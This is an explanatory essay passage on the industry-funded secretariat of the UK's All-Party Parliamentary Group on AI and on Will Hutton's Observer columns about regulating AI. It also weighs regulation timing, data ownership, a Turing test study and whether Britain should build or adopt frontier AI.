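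The group's advisory board gives some evidence of who supports it in 2026. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the brochure for 2026–27, lists 20 board members, 13 of them from companies, including Meta, BT, Deloitte, Cognizant and CMS. The rest come from four universities, the standards body BSI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Thirteen of the 20 work for organisations that paid for the secretariat in 2024–25. Meta is not among the named funders for any year, so a seat on the board does not prove that a member's employer pays.

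### The dispute over industry-backed secretariats

Companies that sell or use AI have an interest in how Parliament regulates it. If they also pay for the body that organises the evidence, they may gain access that a consumer group or small charity cannot afford. The centre has sold this access openly. APPG AI (2023), a leaflet for prospective members, offered businesses a chance to influence the "political and regulatory future" of emerging technologies.

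The Chartered Institute of Public Relations, which represents many lobbyists, has criticised such practices. In its evidence to the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Responses to consultation on guidance* (2022), it called all-party groups an important platform for debate but said that some secretariats had used them for commercial gain. Its example was a secretariat that tried to sell sponsorship of groups to outside funders. It did not name the secretariat, and nothing suggests that it meant the centre, although the centre does seek sponsors for APPG AI. Byline Times has pointed out that a company can also conceal how much it gives by funding a secretariat instead of the group itself, a gap that appears in the AI group's 2024–25 entry.

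A meeting in June 2025 shows why the concern is reasonable. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) lists four witnesses, from Deloitte, the law firm Osborne Clarke, Santander and North Yorkshire Council. The first three organisations were paying for the secretariat at the time. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, also spoke, but none of the four witnesses came from a privacy or consumer organisation. The group's call for AI audits in 2017 raises a similar concern, since Deloitte, PwC and KPMG were among its funders and could expect to earn fees from audits. There is no evidence that they asked for the recommendation, and audits would have imposed costs on other funders, such as Barclays.

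The usual defences of all-party groups are good reasons to let companies give evidence, but weaker reasons to let them pay for the organisation that selects it. Defenders can point out that MPs have small staffs and need expert help, that many of the people who understand AI work for companies, and that the groups have no formal power and have to be open about money. Under the House of Commons rules in force when APPG AI began, a group had to declare in the register any outside funding of its secretariat worth more than £1,500 a year. The argument from transparency depends on that register, which currently names no payers.

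The House of Commons tightened the rules for all-party groups in July 2023, and the new rules have applied in full since the 2024 Parliament, according to The Bench Report, a podcast on parliamentary business. Foreign governments may no longer provide or fund a secretariat. A group that receives more than £1,500 in outside benefits in a calendar year must publish its income and spending. The rules that the Commons Standards Committee recommended also require such a group to produce an annual report and a statement of its checks for foreign government money. Another change limited the number of officers. Fifteen of APPG AI's officers left on 13 December 2023, and it now has four, plus two "honorary" vice-chairs.

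These rules do not stop a company from paying for a secretariat in its own field, and they have not ended confusion about the group's status. Parliament gives all-party groups no official standing, and each group chooses its own secretariat. Yet the 2026 brochure calls the AI group "the only permanent, authoritative voice" on AI in Parliament, and its back page claims that the UK Parliament appointed the centre as secretariat.

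### Advanced AI in the group's programme

The 2026–27 brochure lists 14 evidence meetings over two years, excluding joint events. Most are about the economy, public services or national strategy. The meeting on 18 May 2026 was to examine sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that Britain owns or controls, and how much the country depends on American companies for computing power and models. Other meetings cover driverless cars, welfare, education and robotics.

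No meeting is devoted to catastrophic misuse of AI or to the possibility that people could lose control of it. Artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work, was one of six topics for the meeting on 26 January 2026. Its questions included how to evaluate such systems, how to align them (make them act as people intend) and how countries could oversee them together. A meeting planned for September 2027 includes autonomous weapons. These topics are a small part of the programme, but the centre covered less in 2017, when it excluded general AI altogether.

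The January meeting's best-known witness was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had recently left Meta to start a company working on alternatives to language models. *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by CMS, the law firm on the advisory board, reports that he saw no need to worry about superintelligence yet and compared doing so to worrying about turbojets in 1915. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so the comparison implies a wait of more than 20 years, and the summary gives no evidence for a gap that long. LeCun also expected other designs to replace today's AI agents because today's are too difficult to control. Companies are already using these agents, so the difficulty of controlling them is a reason for concern now.

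Members asked all four witnesses whether Britain needed an AI bill, and none argued for a general law on AI safety. LeCun would support a bill to build infrastructure but not one to regulate the technology. Bob De Caux, an executive at a software company, preferred separate rules for each sector, though he wanted companies to report incidents involving AI agents and keep full records of what the agents do. The physicist Viv Kendon thought a bill premature. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor of machine learning, wanted regulators to understand the technology first and warned against copying either the United States or the EU.

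Some members seemed more worried than the witnesses. One MP asked how parliamentarians could protect the human race and avoid being "hoodwinked", and a peer said the Lords had debated superintelligence twice in the previous three weeks. Outside the group, the campaign organisation ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to support regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They include Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, according to the Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

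## Hutton's own views on AI and the disputes they raise

Hutton stated his own views on AI most clearly in two *Observer* columns, from February 2019 and January 2025. In both he wanted governments to control AI companies more firmly, and by 2025 he also wanted Britain to develop more of the technology itself. The 2019 column contradicted the Big Innovation Centre's advice on regulation and data while Hutton was still a director of its company. Experiments have since undermined a claim he made in that column about the limits of machines.

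### The 2019 column

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user gave it. Three days later, in *Machines are not our masters* (2019), Hutton wrote that OpenAI thought the model too good at writing articles to release before it understood how people might use it. But OpenAI had released a small version with the announcement, and it published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

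Hutton saw good uses for such a system, including computers that could speed-read articles for us, summarise them and answer our questions. Chatbots now do all of this routinely. He was less accurate about how GPT-2 worked, crediting its sophisticated "database" and writing that it had gone far beyond text prediction. GPT-2 had no database; OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it wrote plausible prose simply by making that prediction repeatedly.

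Hutton said companies should be open about their use of AI and accountable for it, with a regulator and a new Companies Act to make sure of this. He also said that people should own their data and that governments should move fast to regulate online content.

The proposal for a new Companies Act fits his earlier work on company purpose. The current Act, from 2006, requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while considering employees, customers and others. A new Act could give those groups a stronger claim, for instance when an algorithm makes money for shareholders by harming the people who use it.

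### The 2025 column

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the US government their safety test results. Hutton attacked the repeal in his *Observer* column six days later, citing dangers from disinformation to AI-controlled nuclear weapons.

The repeal removed a modest safeguard. Biden's order made companies report on their models but gave officials no general power to block a release. It was also not the main protection against AI-controlled nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and revoking the order did not cancel that agreement.

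For Britain, Hutton backed the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the government. The plan came out two weeks before the column, and its 50 recommendations covered computing power, AI in public services and support for "homegrown" AI, which Hutton also wanted. But parts of the plan seem to conflict with his 2019 column. Clifford wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth. He also wanted to change copyright law to make it easier for developers to train AI on other people's work, which a writer who thinks people should own their data would normally oppose.

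Hutton overstated his source when he cited Goldman Sachs for the figure of 300 million jobs "lost". The bank's economists had estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They counted tasks and converted them into jobs. If AI could do 30 per cent of the work of ten accountants, that would count as three exposed jobs, even if all ten accountants kept their posts and spent the time on something else. For the United States, the economists expected AI to replace about 7 per cent of workers and to help 63 per cent do their jobs.

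Goldman Sachs may have been too optimistic. The Guardian (2025), in an editorial on Britain's AI strategy, cited the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks companies are using AI mostly to replace workers. He expects economic gains of less than $1 trillion over ten years, while Goldman Sachs forecast about $7 trillion. The bank also made its estimate in 2023. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so AI can probably do more of people's work than the bank's economists assumed. Hutton had good reason to worry about jobs, but the 300 million figure was not a forecast of unemployment.

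### What changed after 2019

Hutton's focus shifted from companies to countries between the two columns. In 2019 he mostly wanted new duties for businesses. Six years later he was also worried about an American government that had given up on safety rules, and he wanted a British AI sector. His evidence to MPs in October 2025 continued in that direction, focusing on finance for growing companies and on foreign takeovers.

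Hutton, who is president of the Academy of Social Sciences, has also returned to AI as the presenter of its podcast. The academy's *The We Society Podcast* page lists five episodes with AI in the title. In *Will Artificial Intelligence see us lose our jobs?* (2023), he and the economist Daniel Susskind discussed how livelihoods would change over the next decade and how governments should prepare. In *Artificial Intelligence and the next Industrial Revolution*, he and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts discussed whether AI could transform the economy as steam power once did. In *AI and the Future of Public Services* (April 2026), he interviewed Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, about how public institutions could keep people's trust as the technology spread.

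These episodes show Hutton's interests more reliably than his opinions. The notes for *Anxiety, Artificial Intelligence and work*, an interview with the sociologist Anthony Elliott, describe power as "firmly in the hands of Silicon Valley" and governments as sidelined. The tone is close to that of Hutton's columns, but the notes are publicity material that he did not sign.

### Should governments regulate now or review first?

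Seventeen months before Hutton called for fast regulation, the centre advised the House of Lords to review existing law on data before making any new rules. Later events give some support to its caution. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. A law written around GPT-2 in 2019 would probably have aged just as badly, since OpenAI found so little misuse of that model.

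But waiting also had drawbacks, most obviously in regulating content. The British government published its online safety proposals two months after Hutton's column. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first duties to deal with illegal content took effect in March 2025, six years after he called for speed, though the government could have acted sooner. The Guardian cited the Act as proof that a country can enforce its own rules on global platforms, notably pornography sites.

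Whether to wait depends on the kind of rule. A rule about one technique can become useless when developers drop it, but a duty on a bank to explain why its software refused a loan works whatever software the bank uses. Most of what Hutton wanted from companies was of this second kind. The centre's position was close to his on this point. It had proposed a consumer watchdog for AI, and the parliamentary group later called for audits of algorithms.

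The centre had asked for a quick review, which would have delayed new law only a little. But reviews of AI policy have followed one another for years. In January 2026, more than eight years after the centre's advice, members of the parliamentary group were still asking witnesses whether Britain needed an AI bill.

### Should people own their data or share it by default?

Hutton thought people should own the data companies hold about them. Under the centre's Data Charter, everyone would have shared data from birth unless they opted out.

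Owning their data would let people refuse a company's request or demand payment, but ownership is hard to put into practice. A message concerns both its sender and its recipient, and a DNA test reveals facts about relatives who never took one. One patient's records are also worth little on their own, so few people would think them worth bargaining over, and those short of money might sell cheaply.

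The centre's best argument was that gaps in a database mislead the people who use it. UK Biobank, for example, holds health data from 500,000 volunteers. It invited about nine million people, and only around one in twenty joined. The volunteers were healthier than the population as a whole and less likely to live in poor areas. An AI system trained on their records may therefore work less well for the people who did not join.

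Default sharing can also leave gaps in the data once people find out about it. The 2021 plan for GP records led more than a million people to opt out of data sharing in one month, so in that case the default seems to have reduced the public trust the centre hoped to build.

The value of data can be shared without giving each person a property right. Speakers on a panel that Clifford chaired at the Bradford Science Festival considered whether Britain should tax AI's use of its health data, Highfield reports in *How Britain can harness the AI revolution*, written for the National Science and Media Museum. A tax would raise public money without requiring patients to negotiate. It would not help someone who objects to a company seeing their records at all, so the NHS would still need to ask for consent or let patients opt out.

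### Can machines pass for human?

In the 2019 column Hutton denied that machines could behave indistinguishably from people. The usual argument for that view is that people act as they do partly because they feel fear, affection or embarrassment, whereas a machine feels nothing, so its behaviour will eventually reveal that it is a machine. This assumes that only something with feelings can behave as if it had them. That is doubtful even for humans, since an actor can play a grieving father without being bereaved.

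In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed ignoring feelings and testing only behaviour. In his test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If judges do no better than chance, they cannot tell the two apart.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran this version of the test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges were students and paid online volunteers, who talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent with the same instructions, which was statistically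 no different from chance.

Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human only 36 per cent of the time when it had no character to play. Its ordinary manner gave it away, but Hutton's claim was about what machines could do, and a page of instructions was enough to change the result. The judges also took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 23 per cent of the time, so some of them were guessing or easily fooled. But the same pool of judges chose GPT-4.5 about three times as often when it played a character, which carelessness does not explain well.

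Hutton could reply that five minutes of typing is a small part of human behaviour. Jones and Bergen did not test whether a machine could keep up a friendship for ten years or comfort a frightened child in person. They also did not show that GPT-4.5 felt anything. Hutton may be right that machines have no feelings, but the experiment makes it much harder to infer that they will therefore always behave differently from us.

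The column also contained a tension. GPT-2 was alarming because readers might mistake its articles for human work, and a machine that people could always detect would be a poor tool for disinformation. Many frauds also take place in short written exchanges with strangers, so the result matters for the regulation Hutton wanted and strengthens the case for making companies disclose when a customer is talking to a machine.

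### Should Britain build frontier AI or adopt it?

The "homegrown" AI that Hutton supported could mean a British rival to frontier models, the most capable in the world, or British products built on someone else's model. Building a rival would be extremely expensive. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school in Cambridge, put the government's investment in AI at £2 billion. That included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit, which invests in British AI and was recommended in Clifford's plan. At the Bradford event, Clifford said the world would spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure that year. The government's £2 billion, spread over several years, is about 0.5 per cent of that.

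Britain has already had one frontier AI company, the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Four years later, the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale. According to an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, excluding DeepMind reduces Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

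DeepMind's sale to Google seems to support Hutton's complaint that British companies are sold too early. But DeepMind said it joined Google partly for access to computing power. Blocking the sale would have kept the company British without giving it the computers it needed, and the repayment of public grants that Hutton now proposes would not have provided them either.

The Sovereign AI fund has not settled the question of ownership. Darling (2026) used freedom of information disclosures in *Who owns the future?* to report that US owners controlled more than a third of the companies the fund had backed. This is awkward for a fund meant to reduce dependence on other countries. The figure counts companies and does not show how much of the money went to the US-controlled ones. American-owned firms can also employ British engineers and pay British taxes, but they cannot guarantee that Britain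 will keep control of the technology in a dispute with Washington.

Such a dispute has become easier to imagine since Hutton wrote his column. Darling recounts in the New Statesman that in 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide until the controls were lifted. The journalist Rowland Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, described a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. A British hospital or bank that relied on one of those models would have had no say in the decision.

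Clifford nevertheless thinks governments focus too much on building. He favours "muscular adoption", which he bases partly on Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that countries gain more from spreading a general purpose technology through the whole economy than from inventing it. Clifford told the Bradford audience that GPT-5 could not run a hospital, but that in a few years AI might, if Britain worked closely with the developers and shaped the systems to its needs. Tom Forth, who runs the technology side of a British data company, wanted Britain to become indispensable in small niches, such as tools for insuring driverless vehicles.

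Adoption is slower than this suggests. In government, Clifford found that data was often in the wrong place or format and that officials worried about training and compliance. Charlotte Deane, who heads the public body that funds AI research, had met people from 62 universities in a year and thought none of them used AI very efficiently. The benefits may also be uneven, because AI companies and the industries that use AI most are concentrated in London and the South-East. According to an article in Political Quarterly, growth from AI could widen the gap with other regions.

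Adoption can also deepen dependence, depending on what the public sector buys. Suppose an NHS trust wants software that drafts discharge letters. If it buys from a large American supplier, the trust saves time but British developers gain nothing. The Bennett School argued that public bodies tend to do this, and that British AI companies struggle to earn enough without large early customers. If the trust buys from a British start-up, that company gets revenue and experience, but an export ban could still disable the product if it runs on an American model.

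One precaution is to require suppliers to keep a second model ready, preferably one that the NHS can download and run on its own computers. Clifford supports such open models, and The Guardian wanted the government to fund them along with a public cloud. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which creates other security concerns, but no foreign government can withdraw a copy that is already running in Britain. Keeping a second model ready would cost far less than building a national frontier laboratory.

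In July 2026 advisers to Andy Burnham, then the favourite to become prime minister, told the *Financial Times* that they planned to move away from a "US-centric" AI strategy. UnHerd (2026) doubted that there was an alternative, since the United States and China had about 90 per cent of the world's computing power and Europe had produced only three of the most important models of 2024. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommended building particular national strengths and finding allies. Hutton probably agrees about allies, since his March 2026 paper has a chapter on Europe as a "growth driver and strategic ally". Sharing the cost with European countries would make an independent frontier model more realistic than it is for Britain alone, although the partners would have to agree on who controlled it.
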